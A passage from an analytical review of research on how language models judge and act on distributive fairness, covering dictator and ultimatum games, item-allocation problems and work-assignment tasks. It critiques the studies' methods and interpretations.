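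The paper's April 2025 version still uses the October 2024 answers, so the results describe models that developers have since replaced. Newer models also give inconsistent answers. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested how five models ranked moral principles at six levels of severity, then reversed the order of the options. GPT-5.2's ranking stayed the same at three levels and DeepSeek's at one, while the other three models' rankings changed at every level. People also change their answers to moral questions when the order changes.

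Other evidence suggests that models have more stable preferences. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes a study by Mazeika and colleagues, who had 23 models compare pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes. The fitted utility functions were highly coherent, and more so for larger models. But this method treats inconsistencies as random variation, so it can produce a coherent average ranking even if individual answers change with the wording or order. Andrews cites work by Wen in which asking a model to act as an expert, such as an economist, made its choices much less consistent.

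Forced choices can also make a model appear to have a preference when it doesn't. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked about their values. Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of answers were neutral.

### What a stated principle leaves out

A stated answer can show which principle a model endorses under a particular wording, but not how much the model would give up to follow it. In Cappelen and colleagues' formula, the answer reveals the fair share but not the self-interest term added to it. If two models both say that 1,000 units should be split evenly, the one with a self-interest term of 0 will keep 500, and the one with a term of 0.4 will keep 900.

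Endorsing a principle can also leave open how to balance competing aims. Most groups in the veil experiments wanted the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. This is the same as maximising the average if the minimum is zero, and the same as maximising the lowest income if the minimum is as high as possible. Two groups could therefore choose this principle and disagree almost completely about how much average income to give up for the poorest.

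Seror's menus do measure some trade-offs. He estimated how much weight each of the seven models that passed gave to the five statements, and found the weights fairly even. But these weights compare one opinion with another, and no answer required a model to give anything up. Evidence from choices is also needed, particularly because *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research that found substantial differences between the preferences models state and those their choices reveal.

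### Socially desirable answers

People sometimes give the answer that others will approve of instead of the one they believe. There may be no hidden belief behind a language model's answer, because developers train models to give answers that people approve of. Researchers can still test whether a model answers differently when the approved answer is less obvious. If it does, its answer to a direct question may be a poor predictor of its answers and choices in other settings.

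Seror's study contains a possible example. When it could answer freely, Llama 3.2 1B, one of the seven models that passed, answered 0 (strong disagreement) to all five statements. But the ideal answers that Seror estimated from its menu choices were between 2.2 and 2.8. Most of the seven also expressed less agreement in their free answers than in their estimated ideals on three topics: using data without consent, restricting people's autonomy and letting machines make moral decisions. Seror suggests that models under-report their agreement with such statements.

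However, random choices could produce a similar gap. The menus cover both ends of the scale, so a model that chose at random would average close to the middle. An estimated ideal near 2.5 could therefore reflect a moderate view or many random choices. Researchers could check this by applying the same estimation to simulated random choosers. If the simulated choosers' estimated ideals were also close to 2.5, the gap would be weak evidence of socially desirable answering.

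A more direct test would keep the allocation problem the same and vary how obviously the question is about ethics. Researchers could ask a model for a fair split of a bonus in a questionnaire about moral values, then ask it to divide the same bonus in an ordinary payroll spreadsheet. They would need many wordings of each, since any change of wording can alter the answers. If the questionnaire consistently produced more equal splits, that would suggest the model was giving the approved answer, although it could also mean that the model applies a different standard of fairness to payroll decisions.

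Researchers could also offer the model two principles that people find equally admirable, such as rewarding effort and protecting the worst-off. Neither answer would make the model look better, so its choice would be more informative. The researchers would first need to have people rate the principles, because approval may depend on the wording and the country.

Survey researchers use another method, the list experiment, for sensitive questions. In half of the runs, the model would be shown four harmless statements and asked only how many it agrees with. The other half would add a fifth statement, such as "the more productive worker should keep everything they produced". If the average count rose from 2.1 to 2.5, the model would have agreed with the fifth statement in about 40% of runs. If it agreed in only 10% of runs when asked directly, the direct question would probably understate its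 support.

This method depends on accurate counting, and Seror gave models ready-made options because they often made simple arithmetic errors. A model that writes out its reasoning might also answer each statement separately before adding up the total, in which case it would be answering the sensitive question directly.

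## How AI systems divide money when they hold a share

A model can rate an even split as fair and still keep most of the money when it is one of the players. Researchers have therefore run dictator and ultimatum games in which the model receives a share. They usually report the average offer, but very different behaviour can produce the same average. The results also go out of date quickly. The newest model in these experiments, GPT-5 mini, came out in 2025.

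### Early results

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) reran Charness and Rabin's dictator games, in which the dictator picks one of two fixed divisions. Their first draft, from 2023, used versions of GPT-3. The February 2026 version had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek each play every game 100 times. Llama 3 70B leaned towards the selfish option, while the other three leaned towards the larger total. The paper plots the choices for each game but doesn't report what share were selfish overall.

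Horton and colleagues also told the models to care only about their own payoff, only about the total payoff, or only about fairness between the players. The models nearly always chose accordingly. They then looked for the mix of these three instructed characters that best matched the choices of Charness and Rabin's human participants. For GPT-4o, the best mix was 53% self-interested, 37% efficient and 10% inequality-averse. For the other three models, the inequality-averse share was zero. These percentages describe how to combine the instructed characters to imitate people and don't measure the models' own preferences.

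Chen and colleagues fitted the CES formula to GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices from 2023 and to the choices of people who did the same tasks. The weight on the chooser's own payoff was 0.512 for the model and 0.735 for the people. The full estimates imply that the model would pass about 48 of 100 units and people about 18 when exchange is one-for-one. These figures come from fitted parameters, and the researchers don't report how often the model kept everything. They declined to estimate preferences for the version that stated prices in points per unit. In that version, the model tended to buy relatively more for whichever player had become more expensive to pay.

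In *LLM Economicus?* (2024), Jillian Ross, Yoon Kim and Andrew Lo fitted utility functions to models' choices. Some of the biases they found changed with the context, which gives reason to doubt that one stable utility function produced the choices. In *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026), Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues used a similar approach with newer models and found a stronger aversion to inequality.

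### Near-equal splits in open-weight models

Cook and colleagues, most of them economists in the US Federal Reserve system, tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In their version of the dictator game, the recipient can reject the offer, but the dictator then keeps the whole pot. Rejection costs the dictator nothing, so a self-interested dictator should offer zero.

The researchers described the game in three ways. In one, the model played against the user ("You will choose a proportion of the pot (p) to offer to me"). In another, it played as "Player A" against "Player B". In the third, it advised Player A, and the prompt added that Player A's objective was to get as many points as possible. Each model gave 120 answers, and the size of the pot made almost no difference. The table shows average offers as a percentage of the pot, calculated from the published regressions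 for prompts that didn't ask for a rationale:

| Model | Advising Player A | Playing as Player A | Playing against the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 45 | 46 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1 | 44 | 16 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6 | 51 | 29 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30 | 44 | 36 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35 | 47 | 34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 44 | 49 | 49 |
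| Phi 4 | 52 | 45 | 54 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 53 | 54 | 51 |

Gemma 3 kept everything every time, so 100% of its choices were purely selfish. Cook and colleagues don't report this percentage for the other models, but they say the two Llama 4 models alternated between offers near zero and offers near half. If all of Maverick's offers to the user were either zero or half, about 61% of them would have been zero.

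In the advice column, Mistral 7B, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 recommended giving away about half even when the prompt said that Player A wanted the most points. That is bad advice for that goal, and it suggests that these models would answer "about half" almost regardless of the goal. Their even splits in the other two columns are therefore weak evidence of a preference for equality.

Llama 4 Scout and the two Mistral Small models advised Player A to offer almost nothing, so they could find the payoff-maximising answer, yet they offered about half when they played as Player A. Cook and colleagues attribute the difference to the role the model takes. But of the three prompts, only the advice prompt states an objective, and the models may simply have followed it. Asking for advice without stating an objective would distinguish between the two explanations.

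The researchers also ran a "pie game", in which one player divides the pot and the other chooses which part to take. All the models they report on offered close to half. An even split is both the selfish and the fair choice in this game, so the result shows at most that the models could handle the format, and a model that always answered "half" would have passed too.

### Is the aversion to inequality really stronger than in people?

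Cook and colleagues then estimated guilt and envy by adding random noise to Fehr and Schmidt's formula. They report the parameters as logarithms and swap the usual labels, so α stands for guilt and β for envy. When converted from logarithms, the guilt estimates are between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the nine models they could fit, and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. The envy estimates range from 1.1 to 3.3. The human averages they cite, from a meta-analysis by Salvatore Nunnari and Massimiliano Pozzi, are 0.42 and 0.49 for the two parameters. They could not fit Gemma 3 because its answers never varied.

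Guilt parameters above 1 would be remarkable, since Fehr and Schmidt thought even a value of 1 implausible. Cook and colleagues never gave the models a chance to throw money away just to reduce their lead, so we should ask where these estimates come from.

Since an even split alone shows only that guilt is at least one half, any further information has to come from how the offers scatter around half. But every unit passed in this game costs the dictator one unit and changes the gap between the players by two, whatever the size of the pot. If λ stands for the amount of noise, the predicted frequency of each offer depends on just two quantities:

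(2 × guilt − 1) / λ, for offers below half

(1 + 2 × envy) / λ, for offers above half

Two quantities can't determine three unknowns. For Mistral Small 3.1, for example, each row of this table predicts exactly the same frequency for every offer:

| | Guilt | Envy | Noise (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimates | 1.53 | 2.09 | 0.29 |
| Half the noise | 1.01 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| A fifth of the noise | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

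The data do not identify the parameters, so the published values must depend partly on the fitting procedure, perhaps on its starting values. The small standard errors don't rule this out, because a procedure that starts from the same values each time can return similar estimates from every resampled data set.

Part of the conclusion still holds. If envy can't be negative, guilt must be at least 0.70 for Mistral Small 3.1, and the minimums for the other seven high-guilt models range from 0.71 to 1.49. All of these minimums are above the human average. But any level of envy from zero upwards fits the offers equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that the models are more envious than people. It also can't support Cook and colleagues' claim that noise plays only a small part. Varying how much the recipient gains from each unit passed would have separated the three parameters.

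The estimates may also describe only one version of the prompt. For Mistral Small 3.1, they imply an average offer of 43%. This is close to what the model offered as Player A (44%), but it gave the user 16% on average and recommended 1% as an adviser.

### The same payoffs in different words

Cook and colleagues also disguised the dictator game as a currency sale. The user has come back from Japan with yen that an exchange service will buy at full value. An acquaintance wants the yen, and the user can offer a discount. If the acquaintance declines, the user sells the yen to the service instead. The payoffs are the same as in the dictator game, with the discount in place of the gift.

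Most models became less generous. The average discount was 16% for Phi 4 Reasoning and 13% for Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, at most about half of what either model offered in any version of the ordinary game. OLMo 2 recommended 39%, but about 17% when the prompt also asked for a rationale. Both Llama 4 models recommended no discount, and Gemma 3 stayed at zero. Phi 4 still recommended giving up about half (53%). Replacing the acquaintance with the user's best friend made no significant difference to any of the five models in the published regression, which is odd if the models were weighing the buyer's interests.

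Cook and colleagues describe the change as a shift towards self-interest. I think this reads too much into a zero discount. People normally sell currency at the market rate, and doing so is not a refusal to share. The new wording makes the user the payee, but it also removes the idea of a windfall to divide. A model with a fixed sense of fairness could reasonably split a windfall evenly and sell yen at full price.

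The researchers also moved the offers without changing the story. They recorded how a model's internal activity differed between prompts such as "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and "You are a fair and equitable agent". Adding this difference to the model's activity as it played the ordinary dictator game pushed its offers towards zero, and subtracting it pushed them towards half. At extreme strengths, this worked even on Gemma 3. Assigning the models fictional characters had much less effect. The characters explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but at most 6% in any other model's.

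### System prompts and small rewordings

Developers and companies usually give a model standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user writes anything. In a November 2025 paper, Einwiller and colleagues tested how these instructions affect giving, using an empty system prompt, three very short ones, and four long ones that had circulated as the real system prompts of DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini.

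The short prompts had little effect, except on Mixtral 8x7B. The DeepSeek prompt made several models more generous, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, and the Grok prompt also had a large effect on those two. The Claude prompt had no significant effect. Each long prompt contains many instructions, so we can't tell from these results which instruction caused the change.

The models also differed in how their splits changed with the amount and unit of money. DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split throughout. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away a larger share as the amount grew, whereas people tend to give a smaller one. It was also far more generous with "BTC" than with "Bitcoin". A utility function defined over payoffs can't explain that difference, because both names refer to the same currency.

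Einwiller and colleagues report that most departures from an even split favoured the recipient, with Qwen 2.5 7B the main exception. These findings come from plots of how much each model kept. They don't state the share of answers in which the model kept everything.

Llama 3 70B looked selfish when Horton and colleagues had it choose between two fixed divisions, but often gave away most of the money when Einwiller and colleagues let it choose any split of $10. The difference in format may be responsible. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller models in games including the dictator and ultimatum games. Replacing open answers with multiple choice significantly changed the results in about half of the games. But the options in Charness and Rabin's games also have different totals, so the format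 is only one possible explanation.

### Offers that another player can reject

In an ultimatum game, a generous offer may be a precaution against rejection. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models as proposers with stakes of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. They varied whether the responder was a person or another AI system, and whether the model played for itself or advised a user. They ran each combination at least 50 times. They also asked each model for the smallest share it would accept as a responder. The averages across all situations were:

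| Model | Average offer | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

Araujo and Uhlig distinguish three modes of behaviour: payoff-maximising offers close to zero, human-like offers of 40% to 50%, and "altruistic" offers of well over half. The same model can switch between modes. The paper doesn't give the share of offers in each mode.

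The switching is clearest in the regressions that allow every combination of stake and player to differ. For three of the models, these imply the following average offers at stakes of $10 and $10,000 (with slightly negative values set to zero):

| Situation | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma 3 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing for itself against an AI | 54% → 6% | 50% → 5% | 9% → 6% |
| Playing for itself against a person | 50% → 50% | 11% → 29% | 17% → 19% |
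| Advising a user against an AI | 10% → 10% | 0% → 86% | 2% → 0% |
| Advising a user against a person | 49% → 46% | 0% → 7% | 2% → 6% |

DeepSeek-R1 behaved roughly as a sensible human player might, offering people about half and AI systems much less, except in a $10 game that it played for itself. Gemma 3 did nearly the reverse, and its advice to offer an AI system 86% of $10,000 is hard to explain by any theory of fairness or self-interest discussed so far. The regressions predict both models' offers well, with R² values of 0.94 and 0.89.

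GPT-5 mini comes closest to the textbook solution. One of its rationales is that a rational responder should accept any positive amount, so offering 1% is best. This is poor advice against real people, because a user who offered 2% on the model's recommendation would probably get nothing. A strong desire for money would have led GPT-5 mini to offer more, so its small offers look more like an application of game theory.

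Araujo and Uhlig find that all the models give up a large part of the payoff they could have earned, and suggest that training models to be helpful and polite may be responsible. Their measure assumes that a person rejects anything below 25%, so the most a proposer can earn from a person is 75%. An even split gives up one third of that. GPT-5 mini gave up about 60% when it played for itself against a person. Part of that loss must come from offering too little, which politeness can't explain.

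Avoiding rejection should not require offering far more than a responder would accept, and all six models set their own average acceptance threshold below half. The offers above half therefore need a different explanation, even though many of the models' rationales for them treat rejection as the main danger and recommend giving more to be safe. Mistral 7B, for example, advised a user to keep $1 and give an AI system $9.

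Llama 3.3 70B is the most extreme case. When it played for itself against another AI for $10, its average offer was about 92%, but when it advised a user in the same situation, the average was about 7%. Some of the very large offers may come from the wording of the prompt, which said "You have $10 to distribute" and had the model fill in one amount to "keep" and another to "distribute". A model that entered 0 and 10 may have been copying the amount from the prompt instead of giving everything away. The researchers discarded answers that didn't add up to $10, but 0 and 10 do. Renaming the second amount "give to the other player" would be an easy way to test this explanation.

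### Whose money does the model keep?

The money in these games can belong to the model, the user or a fictional player, and what a selfish choice means depends on who owns it. Chen and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5-Turbo to act as a human decision maker. In the "you" and "me" version of Cook and colleagues' game, the model holds the money and the user is the recipient. A model might be generous in that version because it was trained to serve its user, even if it places no value on equality.

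The offers don't consistently show loyalty to the user. Llama 4 Maverick gave the user 20% and a fictional Player B 2%, which is consistent with loyalty. But both Mistral Small models gave the user much less than they gave Player B, and Gemma 3 gave the user nothing.

Araujo and Uhlig's comparison is cleaner, because their advice prompts don't tell the model to maximise anything. On average, the offers DeepSeek-R1 recommended to a user were 13 percentage points lower than those it made for itself. The difference was 10 points for GPT-5 mini and 72 for Llama 3.3 70B. These models kept more for a user than for themselves, which looks like loyalty to a client. If so, the offers a model makes for itself are a poor guide to what it will do as someone's agent, which is its more common role in practice. The difference for Gemma 3 and Mistral 7B was only about one point and not statistically significant,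 although Gemma's average combines large differences in opposite directions.

A dictator game studied by Niszczota and Antoniou bears on whether people would approve of a model that drives a hard bargain for its user. In the study, 1,153 people in Britain rated every possible split of £10. Participants earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one, so the ratings measure what people believe others approve of.

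People gave an even split the highest average rating, whether a person made the decision or had delegated it to a model. They therefore don't seem to think a model is entitled to keep more because it acts for someone else. But they rated the model lower than a person for eight of the eleven splits, including the even one. On a scale from −1 to 1, the gap was 0.20 for an even split and 0.10 for keeping everything. This looks more like a dislike of delegating the decision than a special objection to selfish machines, though the rating for keeping everything was already low and couldn't fall as far.

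A second experiment, with 1,505 people in the United States, used the ultimatum game. People thought it no less appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for a person to do it. As noted earlier, they were more accepting of rejecting an offer when a model had made it, but this difference was significant only for offers of more than half the money. Araujo and Uhlig call offers that large altruistic, so even the recipient may not approve of a model that gives away most of its user's money.

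These ratings don't measure what the user would want. Someone who asks a model to negotiate may prefer it to keep as much as it can, whatever outsiders think. Researchers would at least need to state who owns the money, who receives it and what the owner asked for before interpreting a model's split as a sign of its values.

### Recognising a famous game

The models' training data probably includes writing about these experiments, so a model that recognises the dictator game may repeat what it has learned about the game instead of showing any preference of its own. Cook and colleagues found references to the research literature in the models' reasoning, and they think the currency story worked partly because it drew the models away from that literature. They did not try to separate the models' knowledge of the game from their preferences.

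Some of the rationales seem to be about the wrong game. Phi 4's rationale for offering 40% was that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. Gemma 3's rationale for keeping nearly everything was that the other player would probably accept something rather than nothing. Both arguments apply to the ultimatum game, but in the game Cook and colleagues described, a rejection would have left the model with the whole pot. The option to reject may have caused the confusion, but it can't explain all the even splits, since Einwiller and colleagues found them in a dictator game with no such option.

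Recognition is an almost too flexible explanation, because it can account for both GPT-5 mini and Phi 4. A model that recalls the textbook solution will keep everything, while one that recalls the experiments will offer 40% or 50%. Researchers can test the explanation only if they have separate evidence of what a model recognised, or if the explanation predicts something that a real preference would not.

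Some evidence suggests that the models don't simply copy published results. Horton and colleagues note that Charness and Rabin's paper is almost certainly in the training data of all four models they tested, yet the models' choices were quite different from those of the original participants. Araujo and Uhlig conclude from the models' rationales that copying played little or no role, but this evidence is weaker because, as they warn, a rationale doesn't reliably show how a model arrived at its offer.

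A model might also produce even splits without recognising any game. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model may fall back on "50-50 split" when a task is unfamiliar, because the phrase is so common in text about dividing things. Rewording the instructions wouldn't rule this out, since the phrase would fit nearly any version of them.

Horton and colleagues tried harder to rule out memorisation in another experiment, where they asked GPT-4 whether it was fair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They translated the question into ten languages, replaced the shovels with other goods, and had the model write versions intended to reverse the result. The main pattern, that right-leaning characters found price rises fairer than left-leaning ones did, largely persisted.

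Unusual exchange rates would provide a similar test for the dictator game. Suppose the recipient gets 1.7 units for every unit the model passes. A model that equalizes payoffs would pass 37 of its 100 units, which leaves both players with about 63. A model that repeats the familiar answer would pass 50, and one that maximizes the total would pass everything. A model that keeps all 100 could be either selfish or repeating the textbook solution, so this test would do more to explain even splits than selfish ones.

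## How AI systems divide goods between other parties

When a model divides goods between other parties, it has no share to keep, so researchers don't have to decide what to do with selfish answers. In most of these tests, models have favoured efficiency over equality, even though many split money evenly in dictator games. But the tests use household items or maths problems instead of a fixed sum of money, which affects what the answers can show.

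### Two people and three items

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models from 2024 to find the fairest way to divide items among several people. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In most of the problems the model received nothing, unlike the pirates in Han and colleagues' study. A small example has two people who value three items as follows:

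| | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |

The allocator can leave items unused. Four of the possible allocations each meet a different standard:

| Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Value to each | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 35 and 35 | Equitable |
| A | B | 45 and 40 | Envy-free |
| A | B and C | 45 and 65 | Maximin |
| A and C | B | 80 and 40 | Largest total |

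An allocation is equitable if each person places the same value on their own bundle, or as close to the same as possible. The maximin standard is the Rawlsian principle of making the worst-off person as well off as possible. The last two allocations are also Pareto optimal, meaning nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

In this example, the equitable allocation leaves item B unused, and both people would prefer the envy-free allocation in the second row. Someone who chooses 35 each therefore makes both people worse off for the sake of equality. The main test used ten problems from a 2007 questionnaire by Herreiner and Puppe, and in nine of them the most equal allocation was not Pareto optimal.

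Many people chose equality anyway. In one problem, 32.6% of participants picked the only perfectly equal allocation. GPT-4o picked it once in 100 runs, and the other three models never did. Hosseini and Khanna then changed two of the problems so that every alternative to equality was much more unequal, but the models still did not choose the equal allocation.

However, all four models sometimes left an item unused to prevent envy, even though this lowered the total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose envy-free allocations in 51.1% of its answers, compared with 43.8% for people. Llama 3 70B favoured efficiency more, since 30.8% of its answers produced the largest total without meeting any of the fairness standards.

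One problem added five units of money, which the allocator could divide freely:

| | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person gets one item, in order, they value their items at 45, 40 and 45. Giving the five units of money to person 2 brings everyone to 45, but person 3 still envies person 1, whose item person 3 values at 50. Giving the money to person 3 removes the envy and leaves values of 45, 40 and 50. Neither choice wastes anything, and the allocator's use of the money shows whether it prioritizes equality or avoiding envy.

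People chose the equal version 55.1% of the time and the envy-free version 12.7% of the time. GPT-4o chose the equal version in 8% of its runs and never chose the envy-free version. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose them in 2% and 4% of its runs, respectively, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B never chose either. A preference for the largest total, but not a dislike of waste, could explain why the models so rarely chose equality here, because giving items A and C to person 3 raises the total from 135 to 140.

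### Finding the equal allocation

Hosseini and Khanna also gave the models a menu of four or five allocations, mostly the ones that people had chosen most often. With the menu, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each chose equality more than 80% of the time in the problem where GPT-4o had previously chosen it once in 100 runs and Claude had never chosen it. Random picking would have produced it at most 25% of the time. Across the five problems with menus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B still chose equality in less than 2% of their answers, and Gemini's most common choice in all five was the allocation with the largest total.

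The most likely explanation for GPT-4o and Claude is that they had trouble finding the equal allocation on their own. Even the three-item example has 27 possible allocations, because each item can go to either person or to nobody. Apart from giving both people nothing, only one of these allocations gives them equal value. Finding it requires comparing whole bundles, whereas a model can find the largest total by taking the items one at a time and giving each to the person who values it most.

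The models' written explanations suggest that they often did something like this. Hosseini and Khanna found that the models gave out items one by one to people who valued them highly, and that the explanations contained logical errors and wrong comparisons of values. In the three-item example, this procedure gives one person 80 and the other 40. A model that used it would appear to favor efficiency, whatever its fairness values.

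Another test supports this explanation. When the researchers told GPT-4o that it cared about minimising inequality, it found an allocation that did so only about 17% of the time, and the other models did worse. If a model usually misses a goal it has been told to pursue, missing the same goal without that instruction is weak evidence about its values.

The menu may also have changed the models' objective, because it offered allocations that people like and that a model could compare directly. When the researchers added the share of people who had chosen each option, every model's most common choice changed significantly. The menu results are still better evidence of GPT-4o's and Claude's fairness values, because they don't depend on the models' ability to search for allocations.

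### Fairness in larger problems

*Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on tens of thousands of randomly generated problems. A typical problem had five people and 15 items, and each item had to go to someone. The default prompt asked the model to allocate the items "fairly" without defining the word.

The researchers scored fairness by how close each allocation came to envy-freeness up to one item. Suppose someone values their own bundle at 30 and another person's bundle at 100, including one item worth 40. Without that item, the other bundle is worth 60 to them, so the score for this pair is 30/60, or 0.5. An allocation's score is the lowest score for any pair, with a maximum of 1. They scored efficiency as the total value people received divided by the largest possible total.

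| Allocator | Average fairness score | Average efficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Maximum Nash welfare | 100% | 86% |

The last row shows the results of a standard algorithm that maximises the product of people's values. It gives up a few points of efficiency for a perfect fairness score, while the models give up fairness for efficiency.

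The two scales aren't comparable, though. The fairness score falls to zero if one person gets nothing they value while someone else has two or more items they want. The efficiency score rarely gets that low. A rough calculation from the published settings suggests that random allocation would achieve about three quarters of the largest possible total. The models' efficiency scores are well above that level, but a score of 94% is only about 20 points higher.

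The researchers also varied how much people's overall valuations differed. In the most varied problems, one person could value the full set of items nine times as much as another did. As this variation grew, the models' fairness scores fell quickly while their efficiency scores stayed high. This is the best evidence in the study that the models were trying to maximise total value, because greater variation does not make a fair allocation harder to find. Envy depends only on how a person ranks bundles by their own values, so multiplying all of one person's values by nine does not change it. Letting people take turns picking their favourite remaining item always achieves envy-freeness up to one item, however much their overall valuations differ.

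The models may have favoured a higher total because it was easy to achieve. Cookson and colleagues told them to return only the allocation, without any reasoning, which favours allocating items one at a time. When there were exactly as many items as people, the models were more likely to give everyone one item, even if that lowered the total, so they could evidently produce a balanced allocation when it required no calculation.

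The layout of the values in the prompt had a small effect. The default had one line per person, listing that person's value for every item, and the alternative had one line per item, listing every person's value for it. The alternative made Claude and Gemini slightly more efficient, probably because the highest value for each item was easier to see. Cookson and colleagues describe the effect on fairness inconsistently. They write in their introduction that the alternative made Claude and Gemini slightly fairer, but in their results section that it made them less fair. Describing the items as heirlooms divided between siblings, or as machines shared between corporate teams, made almost no difference.

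Changing the goal had a larger effect. When the prompt defined envy-freeness up to one item and asked for an allocation that met it, all three models became fairer, but their fairness scores still fell as people's valuations diverged. The researchers then presented the same task as a pure mathematics problem, with no mention of fairness or allocating goods. The scores of GPT-4o and Gemini held steady as the valuations diverged, while Claude continued to favour total value.

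Computational difficulty therefore can't fully explain how GPT-4o and Gemini allocated the goods. Something about the word "fair" or the idea of sharing out goods led them to favour the people with the highest values. They may have treated a high value as a sign of need or strong desire, and treated it as fair to give an item to whoever wanted it most. That would be a view about fairness, although it produces the same allocations as maximising the total.

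The models' allocations were considerably fairer on 4,835 real problems from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide goods, than on the random problems. Nearly all of the Spliddit problems had at most five people and 15 items, and each person's values added up to 1,000. The default random problems may therefore exaggerate how unfairly the models would treat users of such a site.

### Sharing out work

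*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a longer task. Each model acted as the allocator for a community of 12 smaller language models of differing ability. It received reading and mathematics questions one at a time and assigned each to a member. Receiving a question counted as a benefit, like an opportunity to work. If the member answered wrongly, the allocator could assign the question again. The task consisted of 63 sequences of 50 questions each.

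After every assignment, the allocator learned how efficient and how equal its choices had been so far. The researchers measured efficiency as the return on investment (ROI), the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them, where longer answers cost more. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient of the number of assignments each member received. The overall score multiplies the two:

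score = (1 − Gini) × ROI

An allocator that gave everyone the same number of questions at an ROI of 40 would score 40. One that raised the ROI to 70 but had a Gini coefficient of 0.5 would score 35. The table shows some of the models alongside simple rules that the researchers ran for comparison:

| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | ROI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025), ranked 1st | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
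| Claude Sonnet 4, ranked 5th | 0.490 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Grok 4, ranked 16th | 0.619 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5 (high effort), ranked 20th | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Assign at random | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Assign to whoever has had the fewest | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Assign to those with the highest ROI so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian orientation, putting group output ahead of equality. The models did distribute the questions unequally, but none had an ROI above 70, compared with 122 for the rule that pursued efficiency alone. GPT-5 had the lowest equality of all 20 models and the second-lowest ROI, so most of its inequality did little to increase efficiency. We would expect a competent utilitarian to gain more efficiency from such an unequal distribution.

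The researchers' analysis suggests another cause. At the start, the allocator saw a public rating of each member's general ability. GPT-5 and other models that rank highly as chatbots tended to keep relying on these ratings, even when members with good ratings performed only moderately. The allocator also saw only the three most recent turns, so it had limited evidence to correct a first impression.

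The overall scores are hard to interpret as a measure of values. Random assignment scored higher than 15 of the 20 models. Two rules, one that puts equality first and one that puts efficiency first, scored higher than all 20, although the researchers chose the formula to reward a balance between the two aims. An allocator with a clear fairness ideal also might not try to equalise the number of questions. For example, a meritocrat would give more questions to members who answered well, and this test can't distinguish that view from a concern for total output.

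The allocators also changed their behaviour easily. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to a single sentence, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. In a separate test of ten models, a prompt that threatened penalties for high inequality raised the average equality score by 0.08 and lowered the average ROI by 6.3. Claude Sonnet 4's equality score rose much more, from 0.49 to 0.72. Appeals to fairness as a value in itself raised equality by only 0.02 on average.

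### An AI spectator for luck and merit

None of these studies tests whether a model favors letting people keep what they earn. The standard spectator experiment does, and Damiano Paoli, an economist at the University of Bologna, has run a version with an AI spectator. He registered the design in *Human Oversight and Aversion to AI Redistributive Decisions* (2025). He planned to use ChatGPT-5, but the October 2025 registration specifies ChatGPT-4.1.

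300 human spectators and the AI each divide earnings between pairs of workers, knowing whether luck or performance decided who earned more. A week later, the human spectators return as reviewers. They see a final division and whether a person or an AI chose it, but not whether luck or performance decided the original earnings. They can accept the division, or pay a small fee to learn what decided the earnings and change the division.

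Paoli has not published full results, but he summarises the main finding in the registration of a follow-up study, *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions* (2026). Reviewers were no more likely to overrule the AI than to overrule a human spectator. He does not report how ChatGPT-4.1 divided the money, so the study does not yet show which fairness ideal the model followed.

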